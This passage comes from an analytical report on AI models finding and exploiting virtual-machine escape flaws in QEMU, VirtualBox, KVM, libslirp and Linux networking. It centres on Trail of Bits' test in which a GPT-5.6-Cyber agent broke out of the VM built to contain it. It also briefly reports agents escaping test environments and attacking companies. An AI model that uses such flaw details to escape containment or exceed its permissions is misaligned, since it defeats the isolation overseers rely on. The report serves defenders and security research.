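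A third experiment started with 100 known Linux kernel flaws. Mythos Preview classified 40 as exploitable and tried to write a local privilege escalation exploit for each. More than half of the attempts worked. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The model's training data may have included some published walkthroughs of these flaws, and the model referred to them in a few cases. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

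Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it failed to exploit any of them in several thousand scans. Its successful kernel exploits were all local attacks, where the attacker already runs programs on the machine and has many ways to arrange its memory and learn addresses. A guest attacking a VMM falls between these two cases, because it can send a virtual device any number of requests but cannot run its own programs on the host.

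All these tests were Anthropic's own. Outside researchers have since built harder ones, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares models on them. One of them, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview gained full code execution on 21 of these flaws, while no other model tested with the same harness did so on any.

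ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. With two hours for each task and common defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, though ExploitBench's creators verified the results on theirs. Neither benchmark tests escapes from virtual machines. The kernel tasks are probably the nearest equivalent, and Mythos Preview was one of only two models that often succeeded at them.

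The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model separately. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it called the model a step up over earlier frontier models, with the clearest improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps.

### Epoch AI's doubts about discovery

Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

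To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had said the two models were equally capable. Epoch AI found that this was partly because early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to separate the models.

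Discovery is harder to measure, because the public benchmarks for it have all become too easy. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations and found that the total exceeded its 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. This increase is weaker evidence for the model than it appears, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

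Two other pieces of evidence suggest that older models were already good at finding flaws. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is presumably easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so this result may be weak evidence about less examined code.

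Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is a very capable bug finder, but that its practical advantage over older models on a fixed budget is unclear. Epoch AI expects the likely gains to be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Both would save human reviewers time, though Claude's tendency to overrate critical flaws limits the gain from better judgement.

The VMM flaw falls on the uncertain side of this division because Mythos Preview found it but could not exploit it. The case shows that a language model can find a guest-reachable flaw in a memory-safe VMM. Carlini and colleagues do not report giving an older model the same VMM and budget, so it is unclear whether finding such a flaw required Mythos Preview.

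## Rediscovered flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox

Mythos Preview could not exploit the VMM flaw it found. Three weeks after Anthropic announced that model, the security firm Calif reported that Claude had written a working escape from QEMU, but Calif's researchers could not tell whether Claude had discovered the flaw or learned of it from QEMU's published fix.

Calif targeted UTM, a program that runs virtual machines on Macs. UTM includes its own copy of QEMU, and Calif noticed that this copy, version 10.0.2, was older than the current release. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) describes two opening requests. One asked Claude to look for flaws that QEMU's developers had fixed since UTM's version and that would allow an escape on UTM. The other asked it to audit QEMU for a new escape that would work on a Mac. After a handful of further prompts, Claude had written about 1,500 lines of C that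 opened the Calculator app on the host when run inside a vulnerable guest. Security researchers often open a calculator as harmless proof that they could have run any program. Calif names the model only as "Claude", so it is unclear whether this was Mythos Preview or a publicly available model.

### The 2023 change that exposed the flaw

The flaw is in virtio-gpu, QEMU's virtual graphics card. When a guest requests an image of a certain width and height, QEMU calculates how many bytes of host memory the image needs. It did this with 32-bit numbers, which wrap around to small values when they get too large, so a request for an extremely wide image could make QEMU reserve far too little memory. QEMU still recorded the requested width and used it in later checks, so the guest could write well past the end of the reserved memory.

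The faulty calculation did no harm for years. QEMU handles images with a library called pixman, which used to reserve the memory itself after checking for overflow. QEMU used the faulty result only to track how much memory each guest had taken. In 2023 a developer changed this to support Windows hosts, where QEMU has to reserve the memory itself to make it shareable. QEMU then passed pixman a block of memory whose size came from the faulty calculation. Pixman doesn't check for overflow when the caller supplies the memory, because the caller is expected to do so, and nobody had added a check to QEMU.

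When fixing the flaw, Marc-André Lureau (2026), in *virtio-gpu*, noted that QEMU's code still had a comment saying that pixman checked for overflow. The fix uses 64-bit arithmetic and adds an explicit check. Like the QEMU flaw, the use-after-free that Amazon's employees found in KVM began when a developer rearranged working code.

The 2023 change first appeared in QEMU 8.1, so some older systems were safer than newer ones. Debian's *CVE-2026-3886* lists Debian 11 and 12, which ship earlier versions, as never affected.

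### From a write to an escape

The flaw lets an attacker write outside the image's memory but not read outside it, so on its own it was mostly useful for crashing QEMU. Claude obtained the missing read by combining three unrelated QEMU features. This step took only one prompt, and Ryan A. found no earlier published QEMU escape that had obtained a read in the same way.

Ryan A. calls this, as far as Calif knows, the first documented case of an AI devising such a technique creatively. Calif has an interest in that claim, because its series of posts showcases what its staff can do with frontier models. Carlini and colleagues had also described elaborate exploits by Mythos Preview three weeks earlier, so whether this case was the first depends on what counts as creative. But the researchers' part in writing the exploit seems to have been small, since the whole prompt log is about a dozen one-line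 messages. When they reported that the program crashed under UTM, Claude rewrote it, and it changed its approach twice more when macOS's protections or memory layout got in the way. According to Ryan A., nobody pointed it to the answer in any of these cases.

After some discussion of how serious the escape was, Calif added a note on its limits. The attack works on UTM only under two conditions:

- The virtual machine runs in emulation mode. By default, UTM uses Apple's own virtualization software and bypasses QEMU.
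- The user has turned on QEMU's remote display server, which UTM leaves off.

Even then, the attacker's code remains inside the sandbox that macOS puts around apps, so a full escape would need a second flaw. Ryan A. doubts that the sandbox is very strong but acknowledges that Calif has not broken it. The attack still counts as an escape under the definition used by QEMU's developers.

According to Ryan A., the remote display server is on by default in many server deployments, including those built with Proxmox and OpenStack. Servers may therefore have been more exposed than Macs, though a well-configured server also confines its QEMU processes.

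### Discovery or patch reading

Calif learned only afterwards that Xiaobye, a researcher at the security firm DEVCORE, had already reported the flaw through the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI). ZDI, run by the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's makers. ZDI's *QEMU calc_image_hostmem Integer Overflow Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) gives the date of Xiaobye's report, and Lureau posted the fix on a public page five months later.

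| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | ZDI reports the flaw to QEMU's developers |
| 11 March 2026 | The fix becomes public |
| 21 April 2026 | QEMU 11.0.0 comes out with the fix |
| 28 April 2026 | Calif publishes its escape |
| 24 May 2026 | Planned release of QEMU 10.0.10 and 10.2.3 with the fix |
| 9 June 2026 | ZDI publishes its advisory |

When Calif published, no version in QEMU's 10.x series had the fix. Within weeks, Michael Tokarev's *Patch Round-up for stable 10.0.10* (2026) included it, as did Tokarev's list for version 10.2.3. Some distributions took longer to backport it. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-3886* (2026) gives the flaw high priority because it allows an escape, but still listed two long-term releases as vulnerable on 27 August.

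Claude could have found the flaw by reading the fix. Calif asked for this kind of comparison in its first request, and the fix was easy to recognise. In the accompanying message, Lureau gives the CVE number and ZDI's reference, identifies the 2023 change that caused the problem, and warns of reads and writes outside the image's memory. Calif deliberately used Claude this way for another post in the series, giving it Apple's security notes for a macOS update and asking it to work through the fixed flaws and write exploits for the most interesting ones.

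Alternatively, Claude may have found the flaw independently. Calif had asked for a new flaw in its second request, and a size calculation that uses numbers supplied by the guest is an obvious place to look. Any careful reader of the graphics card's code might have questioned it, as Xiaobye presumably did.

Ryan A. writes that the transcript does not settle the matter, but does not explain why. One difficulty is that a model will open the graphics card's code whether it is comparing two versions of QEMU or auditing QEMU from scratch. Claude might also have combined the two methods, noticing from the comparison that a function had changed and then working out the flaw for itself. A log of its actions would look much the same in each case, and a model's own account of how it got an idea is not reliable evidence.

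The model seems more likely to have read the patch, given the first request and how clearly the developers had labelled the fix. It is less likely to have recalled the fix from training, because the fix had been public for only seven weeks, probably too short to have entered the training data of a model in use that April.

The only uncertainty is how Claude found the flaw. The fix does not explain how to obtain a memory read, and ZDI had not yet published even its short advisory. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can build an escape from a known flaw in QEMU, however it learned of the flaw.

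The two explanations imply different periods of danger for defenders. If Claude read the fix, the danger began on 11 March, when anyone could compare the old and new code, and lasted on each machine until its copy of QEMU had the fix. Projects that bundle QEMU, as UTM does, are particularly exposed because they have to notice the fix and ship it themselves. Before each release, UTM's developers might make a request similar to Calif's first one, asking a model which security fixes their copy lacks.

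If Claude found the flaw without help, the months before the fix were dangerous too. Between October and March, QEMU's developers and ZDI knew about the flaw, but users could not yet patch it. Coordinated disclosure, which keeps a report private until a fix or deadline, relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. That is harder to count on if anyone with a frontier model can find it in an afternoon's audit. The developers' best response would be to run such audits first and quickly fix what they find.

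A public fix can also lead readers to similar mistakes in nearby code. In July 2026, QEMU's developers fixed a similar size calculation in vhost-user-gpu, a separate program in the same code base that does much the same job as the virtual graphics card. Lureau's *vhost-user-gpu* patch follows the approach of the March fix. It is not known whether the people who reported the second flaw got the idea from the first fix, which had been public for four months.

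### Cyera's search of VirtualBox

Four months before Calif's post, the data-security company Cyera published a similar account of Oracle's VirtualBox, a popular program for running virtual machines on desktop computers. In *Escaping the Guest* (2025), Cyera's Vladimir Tokarev (not the Michael Tokarev who prepares QEMU's releases) describes using language models to look for flaws in VMSVGA, VirtualBox's virtual graphics card.

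In their first attempt, the researchers ran Semgrep, a tool that scans source code for suspicious patterns, and got thousands of warnings. They then had Claude 4.1 Opus sort these by whether a guest could reach the code and whether other code already made it safe. The model went through hundreds of warnings without finding a critical flaw. It usually saw only a fragment of the program at a time, so it reported checks as missing when they existed elsewhere. Vladimir Tokarev also suspects that the warnings led the model to focus on risky-looking functions instead of the program's logic.

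For the second attempt, the researchers dropped Semgrep and had the model follow data from the guest through the code to where it could do damage. Their prompt defined the relevant types of flaw, listed the ways a guest can reach the host and gave worked examples of similar flaws. Cyera calls this "fine-tuning", which normally means further training, but the researchers changed only the prompt.

The model's first major lead was wrong. It reported a use-after-free that would occur if two guest commands ran at the same moment, and the researchers tried and failed to trigger it. After they gave the model more of the surrounding code and documentation, it found that VirtualBox handles these commands one at a time, which the file it had first examined did not show.

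The second lead was a real flaw, closely resembling the one in QEMU. One command moves a rectangle of pixels within the card's video memory. VirtualBox checked that the rectangle would fit, but used 32-bit arithmetic, which could wrap around to a small number. When it did, the check passed, and the copy, which used 64-bit addresses, could land outside the video memory. Oracle's fix uses 64-bit numbers in the check as well.

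The model also helped write a test program, producing a first working version in under 30 minutes, while Vladimir Tokarev would have expected it to take about three days. The test crashed VirtualBox, and the researchers then found their own data in the processor's registers, which is good evidence that the guest could write to host memory. Tokarev also describes how an attacker could turn this into full code execution, but the published demonstration stops at the crash.

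According to the same post, models of the time could handle two or three steps of reasoning about an exploit but often lost track over twenty. Calif's escape from QEMU, published four months later, required a long chain of such steps. Different targets or prompts may explain part of the difference, but it is also consistent with the improvement in exploitation that Anthropic measured between its own models.

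Cyera has a commercial reason to present its method favourably. In its post, Cyera advertises an approach that can find "expert-level vulnerabilities systematically and at scale", but the evidence is one flaw that Oracle already knew about. The description of the failed first phase and the false lead is more useful, because a company gains little by inventing its own failures.

### What "independently" can show

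Oracle told Cyera that its report was valid but that the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) had already reported the same flaw, CVE-2025-53024. ZDI's *(Pwn2Own) Oracle VirtualBox VMSVGA Integer Overflow Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) credits the flaw to a six-person team called Prison Break, which had used it at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. ZDI reported the flaw to Oracle on 21 May 2025 and published its advisory on 15 July, after Oracle had issued a fix.

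Cyera says it discovered the flaw independently but gives no date for its search or its report. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, three weeks after ZDI's advisory. If Cyera used that model in its failed first phase, its successful search came after the fix was public. The advisory named the graphics card and identified the flaw as an integer overflow, which would have narrowed the search considerably. Nothing in Cyera's account suggests that its researchers had read the advisory, and they may have misnamed an earlier model. But a reader cannot rule out an indirect hint, such as in the choice of device or the example flaws in the prompt.

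A model can also benefit from older knowledge that its users never mention. VirtualBox's graphics card imitates one designed by VMware, which also makes virtualization software. In 2009, Kostya Kortchinsky presented an escape from VMware called Cloudburst, and a passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Virtual Machine escape* shows that it exploited mistakes in the same rectangle-copying command. A model trained on security literature has probably come across this talk. The model could sensibly look for a flaw in VirtualBox by remembering that the command had been dangerous in VMware, as human experts do, but that is a different skill from spotting a new kind of flaw in unfamiliar code.

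The device was also a popular target, so a duplicate is not very surprising. Another entrant at the same contest used an out-of-bounds write in VMSVGA, according to a second advisory from the Zero Day Initiative (2025). That September, ZDI reported another VMSVGA integer overflow to Oracle.

"Independently" can therefore mean that the researchers did not know about the earlier report, or that nothing derived from it reached the model. Cyera can vouch for what its researchers knew, but it has not shown that the model received nothing derived from the report. Calif claims neither kind of independence, since it asked Claude to look at fixed flaws.

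The duplicate VirtualBox finding shows that Cyera's method produced at least one real result among its false leads, because Oracle and ZDI had confirmed the flaw. It shows much less about whether the method can find flaws that skilled people have missed, which matters most to a defender who has already applied every published fix.

Researchers could make a rediscovery more informative by giving the model only source code from before the fix, cutting off its internet access and choosing a flaw published after its training ended. They could also publish a cryptographic hash of their findings straight away, as Carlini and colleagues did. Neither Calif nor Cyera describes these precautions. The Firecracker flaw that Anthropic reported does not raise the same doubt, because AWS had not yet published a fix.

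## Trail of Bits tests GPT-5.6-Cyber against a QEMU/KVM machine

In the Calif and Cyera cases, nobody could tell how much of the model's success depended on flaws that other people had already found. In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits ran a test that more clearly separates the model's own discoveries from known flaws. Each time an AI agent escaped the virtual machine meant to contain it, or came close, Dinaburg removed the known flaws it had used and let it try again.

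The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained this version further to find zero-days, combine several flaws into an exploit and refuse fewer security requests, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains. Only approved users can use it. Trail of Bits had preview access through Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI to help secure open-source software.

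### The target and the task

Dinaburg wanted to know whether the agent could escape from the kind of virtual machine Dinaburg would normally use to contain it. The host was Dinaburg's development machine, which had an AMD Zen 3 processor and ran Debian 12. The guest also ran Debian 12, with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, according to *VAPIC writable ROM alias can escape the option-ROM window*, a bug report Dinaburg later filed with QEMU. QEMU's developers list this type of virtual machine, when used with KVM, among those that should isolate a hostile guest.

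Dinaburg told the agent that it was in a capture-the-flag hacking contest. To win, it had to break out of the guest and read a flag file on the host. It could do anything inside the guest, and it could download source code and research papers. It had to log its findings, mainly so that Dinaburg could follow the work.

The agent ran on the host and logged in to the guest over the network. Dinaburg chose this arrangement because failed attempts were likely to crash the guest, which would have stopped an agent running inside it. Because the agent was on the host, it could have cheated by opening the flag file directly. Dinaburg accepted this risk because the machine held nothing important and a person could check any finished exploit for cheating.

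Dinaburg gave little guidance after the opening instructions, but updated the host between rounds to make the task harder. Otherwise, Dinaburg mainly restarted the computer by hand whenever the agent froze its kernel.

### The Januscape attempt

The host froze after about an hour. Dinaburg could still read the agent's output in an open session. The agent had found that the host's kernel lacked the fix for Januscape, the KVM flaw Kim had disclosed a few weeks earlier. It had written an exploit and run it, but the exploit crashed the host instead of taking it over.

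This host was behind on its updates. Debian's security tracker lists Januscape as fixed in kernel version 6.1.177-1. Dinaburg's later bug report lists the same version, with a build date of 16 July. Dinaburg installed the newest Debian 12 kernel before the next round.

Dinaburg writes that no public exploit for Januscape existed, which is true of a full escape, but Kim's program for crashing the host was already public. The agent's attempt had the same visible result as that program, so it is hard to say how much the agent added.

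Dinaburg nevertheless counts the attempt as "Escape 0" and writes that the agent escaped three times. CyberInsider, a security news site, says only that the attempt locked up the host. Dinaburg has no doubt that the exploit would have worked after more revision, and Kim's kvmCTF reward shows that a full escape through Januscape is possible. But the agent didn't achieve one, so the test produced two escapes and one crash.

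### The libslirp escape

With Januscape fixed, the agent turned to libslirp, the library that gave the guest its network connection. Debian 12 shipped version 4.7.0, which mishandled "urgent" data, a rarely used feature of internet connections. An attacker with root access in the guest could use this flaw, CVE-2026-9539, to read gigabytes of the host process's memory. The library's developers had already released a fix.

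The agent also found a second fix in libslirp's history that was missing from Debian's copy. Libslirp's developers had treated the flaw it fixed as an ordinary bug and had not requested a CVE number. By combining the two flaws, the agent could read and write arbitrary host memory, and Dinaburg calls the rest of the escape trivial.

The first fix was missing because Debian's security staff had postponed it for Debian 12. Debian's *CVE-2026-9539* records that they considered the flaw a minor issue because it only allowed reading. OSV's *CVE-2026-9539* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives it a medium score of 6.5 out of 10 for the same reason. Both judgements are reasonable for the flaw on its own, but combining it with the unlabelled bug made an exploit possible. Rating flaws one at a time tends to underestimate such pairs, especially if one of the two has no security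 label.

A newer system would have blocked this escape. Debian 13 already had the fix for CVE-2026-9539, and *USN-8550-1* (2026) announced one for Ubuntu on 15 July. Debian 12 had just moved from regular support to a separate long-term support team, on 12 July. That team will provide security updates until June 2028, but Debian's *Security support for Bookworm handed over to the LTS team* (2026) encourages users to upgrade where they can. Dinaburg had stayed on Debian 12 because it changes slowly and still receives security fixes, a common reason for running an older release.

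### The zero-day escape

Dinaburg next downloaded the latest source code for QEMU and libslirp and built QEMU with only the features the guest needed, but kept Debian's host kernel. This time the agent needed about 12 hours.

A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so on a job this long the harness has to condense earlier work into summaries several times. The agent also handed many smaller tasks to other agents. Trail of Bits found the agent's persistence through this one of the most impressive parts of the test. In December 2025, Cyera's researchers had reported that models often lost track of an exploit over twenty steps.

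The agent abandoned several approaches. It looked for services on the host that the guest could reach over the network and found CUPS, the standard Linux printing software, with a known flaw that Debian 12 had not fixed. It could overwrite files through CUPS, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can access, kept it from reaching the flag. It then noticed that Dinaburg had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. It tried to read host memory through one of those flaws, but the results were too unreliable to use.

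Finally, it searched the source code of the host kernel, QEMU and the libraries QEMU uses. The escape it built relied on four flaws, three of them zero-days.

The QEMU flaw is in a feature called VAPIC, which lets a guest make a small piece of its virtual firmware writable. QEMU did not check that the memory the guest specified belonged to that firmware. As a result, an administrator in the guest could alter code that runs in System Management Mode, a processor mode reserved for firmware and inaccessible even to the guest's kernel. Dinaburg suggested that QEMU accept only the memory range where it had loaded the firmware.

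This flaw breaks a barrier inside the guest, not the one between guest and host. The two KVM flaws were more damaging. Like Januscape, they are mistakes in how KVM keeps track of shadow pages, the merged page tables it builds for some guests. In one, KVM reused a shadow page whose role no longer matched the guest's own tables, which gave the guest write access to host memory. The kernel's developers had already fixed this mistake but had not recognised it as a security issue, so the fix never reached Debian's kernel. In the other, KVM failed to update a shadow page after the guest changed the tables behind it. Trail of Bits is withholding further details until the fix reaches the stable kernel versions.

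KVM now needs shadow pages mainly for nested virtualization, so the escape probably depended on that feature, although Dinaburg doesn't list it as a condition. If so, the escape was another result of neglect of the part of KVM that contained Januscape and Zapscape.

The last of the four was a new flaw in libslirp, which copied more data than a network packet contained. The table lists these flaws and the others the agent found, with their status when Trail of Bits published its account.

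| Attempt | Component | Patch status |
|---|---|---|
| Januscape | Linux KVM | Fixed in Debian 12, but not yet installed on the host |
| libslirp escape | libslirp (CVE-2026-9539) | Fixed at the source, missing from Debian 12 |
| libslirp escape | libslirp (no CVE number) | Fixed at the source, missing from Debian 12 |
| Zero-day escape | QEMU | Reported, not fixed |
| Zero-day escape | Linux KVM | Fixed at the source after the agent found it |
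| Zero-day escape | Linux KVM | Fixed at the source, missing from Debian 12 |
| Zero-day escape | libslirp | Reported, not fixed |
| Not used | libslirp | Reported, not fixed |
| Not used | CUPS | Fixed at the source, missing from Debian 12 |
| Not used | QEMU | Fixed after the agent found it |
| Not used | QEMU | Reported, not fixed |

Six of the eleven were zero-days, so the agent was not limited to published flaws. Some of the unused flaws were also serious. One let a guest overwrite QEMU's memory through its emulated graphics, but the agent couldn't reach the faulty code because Dinaburg had started the guest without a display.

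### Flaws without a security label

Debian 12 lacked the fixes for two of the flaws the agent used because nobody had labelled them as security fixes. A fix for the VAPIC flaw could be missed for the same reason. Dinaburg reported that flaw confidentially but was unsure whether it qualified as a security issue on its own.

QEMU's developers generally treat a misbehaving virtual device as an ordinary bug if only a guest administrator can trigger the problem and it harms only the guest. They also fix low-severity flaws as routine bugs, usually without a CVE number. These rules limit how many security reports the developers must handle about guests that harm only themselves. But distributors rely on security labels to decide what to backport, so an unlabelled flaw may stay on older systems for years after its fix is public. An agent can look for such flaws by comparing old and new source code,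 even without a security label.

A reader's comment on *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a reply from Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer, who said that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed the VAPIC feature and that it should be retired. If the comment is accurate, a Debian guest was exposed to a flaw in code it did not need.

### The Firecracker run

Dinaburg also ran the agent against Firecracker, the small Rust VMM from AWS. The agent again found a way to freeze the host, using Linux kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed, but it did not escape the virtual machine.

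Firecracker has neither the VAPIC feature nor libslirp, so the agent could not reuse the escape it had built for QEMU. But Firecracker depends on the host's kernel, where the agent found the flaws that froze the machine. A freeze would be a nuisance for someone containing one agent on a spare computer, but much worse for a cloud provider with other customers on the same server.

Trail of Bits calls Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target" but allows that the agent might have escaped with more time. The comparison is weak evidence that Firecracker is harder, because Dinaburg doesn't say how long the Firecracker run lasted and a single failure could be bad luck. Still, the agent had succeeded against two versions of the QEMU set-up, so the difference is probably due at least partly to the design.

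### Whether an ordinary virtual machine still contains an agent

Dinaburg concludes that nobody can now assume that an ordinary virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, made a stronger claim when he introduced a quotation from the post with the words "It won't work". One well-documented escape is enough to show that this assumption is unsafe, but not that virtual machines generally fail.

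Running the agent on the host probably helped it most. It could see the host's kernel, QEMU version and settings, whereas an attacker in a guest would have to infer much of this. Dinaburg also restarted the machine after each crash, so the agent could keep trying. An agent confined to a guest would lose its environment when it crashed the host, and the crash would probably alert the owner.

The agent's position may have mattered for the VAPIC flaw in particular. According to the QEMU bug report, an attacker can use the flaw only if the guest goes to sleep and then wakes up, so it would not work on a cloud server that never sleeps. Dinaburg argues that an attacker could prepare the guest and wait for someone to wake it in the normal way, but doesn't say what woke the guest during the test. An agent on the host may have been able to wake it itself.

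The host was also less well defended than a production server should be. The command in the bug report starts QEMU by hand without its system call filter, so the process probably also lacked the confinement that management software normally adds. With that confinement, the libslirp escape might have left the agent inside a process that could not read the flag. Confinement is less certain to stop the zero-day escape, because its KVM flaws gave the guest access to host memory at a level below the kernel's restrictions on processes.

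The libslirp escape worked almost entirely because the distribution was old. Age matters less for the zero-day escape, since only one of its four flaws came from the old kernel. A fully current kernel would have broken that chain, but the agent might have found another flaw to use instead. The disabled processor protections don't weaken the result much either, because the agent gave up on attacking the processor and used no processor flaws in its escapes.

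Internet access was another advantage. One reader of Schneier's blog doubted that the agent would have had much success without outside research. That seems right for the escape through published libslirp flaws, because the agent could hardly have known they had been fixed without seeing the newer code. The objection is less convincing for the zero-days, because an agent with the source code could have searched it offline. People who give an agent a virtual machine usually want it to have internet access so that it can download software.

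The test involved one machine and one tester, and Dinaburg didn't repeat any round to measure how often the agent succeeds. Trail of Bits also works with OpenAI, which benefits when its model looks capable. But other people can check much of the account. Dinaburg reported the new flaws to the developers, who have fixed some of them. According to the bug report, Dinaburg demonstrated the full escape in practice. The post also describes the agent's failures, such as its attacks on CUPS and Firecracker.

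Few people can currently run the same agent. In OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Most of that gap comes from Sol's refusals rather than a lack of skill. With its outer safeguards removed, Sol did better than the specialised model on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 steps. A general-purpose model might therefore manage a similar escape if it failed to refuse, although Dinaburg did not test one.

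Dinaburg's narrower claim still holds despite these limits, at least for a set-up that many developers use, in which a virtual machine runs on their own computer with ordinary settings and internet access. The owner would need some reason besides the virtual machine itself to believe that a capable agent will stay inside. The test is much weaker evidence about cloud servers, because cloud providers confine the VMM, typically don't use libslirp and would notice a host that kept crashing. But those servers may run the same KVM code, and a guest that can reach it can attempt the part of the escape that didn't depend on QEMU or the network library Dinaburg chose.

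## PwnEscape: a flaw in Linux networking found during a public bounty challenge

Trail of Bits' agent escaped from QEMU but not from Firecracker, and it never attacked a commercial cloud service. The same month, on 18 August, the cloud development company Vercel (2026) announced a contest that would pay up to $1 million in total to people who could break out of Vercel Sandbox, its commercial cloud service for running untrusted code in Firecracker microVMs. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai, whose team worked with a general-purpose OpenAI model, found a flaw that exposed host memory on Vercel's production servers. Yibelo named it PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999). A later lab demonstration, reported in November, used the flaw to take over a Firecracker process and run code as root on the host.

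### The target and the rules

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, presented the contest as a response to recent incidents with AI agents. According to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies. Vercel's chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, had also used an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model did not escape, but it mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer.

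Vercel runs the service on whole physical servers in EC2, the part of AWS that rents out computers. Each sandbox gets its own Firecracker microVM, which runs the customer's code in a container. Vercel treats only the microVM as a security boundary and assumes an attacker already controls the guest's kernel. A firewall on the host, where the guest cannot change it, limits which addresses the sandbox can contact.

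The contest ran for two weeks on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne, ending on 1 September. Rewards ranged from $1,000 to $50,000, with the most for a flaw that would let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Vercel paid nothing for an escape from the container into the guest's kernel. It also required a live demonstration of each flaw, rather than a finding based only on reading code, which kept out the plausible but false reports that language models can produce.

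The rules listed attacks on the microVM separately from attacks on the firewall. Yibelo's flaw did not fit this division neatly, because it was in networking code but broke the separation between guest and host.

### How a checked header became wrong

A network packet carries a checksum, a number calculated from its contents that lets the receiver detect damage. To save work, a guest can send a packet with the checksum unfinished and leave the calculation to the host. It attaches metadata specifying which part of the packet to include in the calculation and where to write the result. An attacker who controls the guest can choose this metadata.

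When the packet arrives, the host kernel checks its header, including the field that records the header's length. If the kernel later has to split the packet into fragments, it first finishes the checksum and writes the result where the metadata indicates. The kernel did not check that this location was outside the header, so a guest could make it overwrite the checked length with a larger one. The code that splits packets then used the new length and copied neighbouring host memory from beyond the end of the packet. The kernel sent those bytes out in packets that the attacker could read.

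According to iTnews, Yibelo summarised the flaw by saying that separate parts of Linux could each trust a different version of the same packet. Felix Wilhelm's KVM escape also relied on a change made after a check, but the guest had to alter its memory in the short interval between the check and the use of the data. In PwnEscape, the host kernel makes the change itself as a normal part of sending a packet, so the attacker doesn't have to win a race. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* quotes Yibelo describing the leak as "repeatable".

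Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*, an article for the German site Hardwareluxx, that kernel developers traced the mistake to Linux 2.6.27, released in 2008. It survived about two years longer than Januscape, likely because a normal guest never requests a checksum inside the header, so ordinary use would not have revealed the problem. Neglect of an optional feature cannot explain this, because cloud guests send packets through virtio network cards all the time.

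Yibelo's view that PwnEscape exposes "an entirely new class of attacks in Linux networking" seems too broad, because Red Hat's *Bug 2525413 (CVE-2026-80590)* describes a separate, earlier flaw that also involved untrusted packet metadata. That metadata concerned the splitting of large packets, and the developers' fix removes it from fragments before the kernel reassembles them. The newer part of Yibelo's finding is that a delayed checksum can rewrite a field the kernel has already approved.

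The explanation attached to that earlier fix also notes that the kernel already accepts unfinished checksums on fragments and completes them when it splits the packet for forwarding. PwnEscape exploits that same step. A developer working on a closely related flaw had therefore considered the step and apparently seen no danger in it.

### Why another VMM would not have helped

Firecracker emulates few devices and is written in Rust, but neither protected against this flaw. Firecracker passes a guest's packets to a TAP device, and the host kernel handles them from there. QEMU does the same in its simplest network configuration, so switching between the two would leave the vulnerable kernel code in place.

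The same applies to the software that manages virtual machines. *CVE-2026-99999*, a notice from the hosting company ITLDC, warns customers that changing their control panel does not remove the vulnerable kernel. The flaw was not in KVM either, although Rauch first announced it as a "KVM zero day".

PwnEscape was also harder to avoid than Januscape and Zapscape, which operators could block by switching off nested virtualization. Its main requirement is a virtio network card connected to the host's networking code, which few operators could do without. A guest with no network card would presumably have been safe from this flaw, but of little use to most customers.

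Operators could filter out the malformed packets on the host. *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, a report from the French technology site Clubic, describes how the hosting company Hetzner set up temporary protection with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. Customers could not repair the host by installing anything inside a guest.

### From a memory leak to control of a host

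On Vercel's production servers, the researchers demonstrated a leak of about 32 bytes of host memory per packet. Clubic reports that they achieved full control only on their own lab machines. Their tests also crashed a host and every virtual machine on it.

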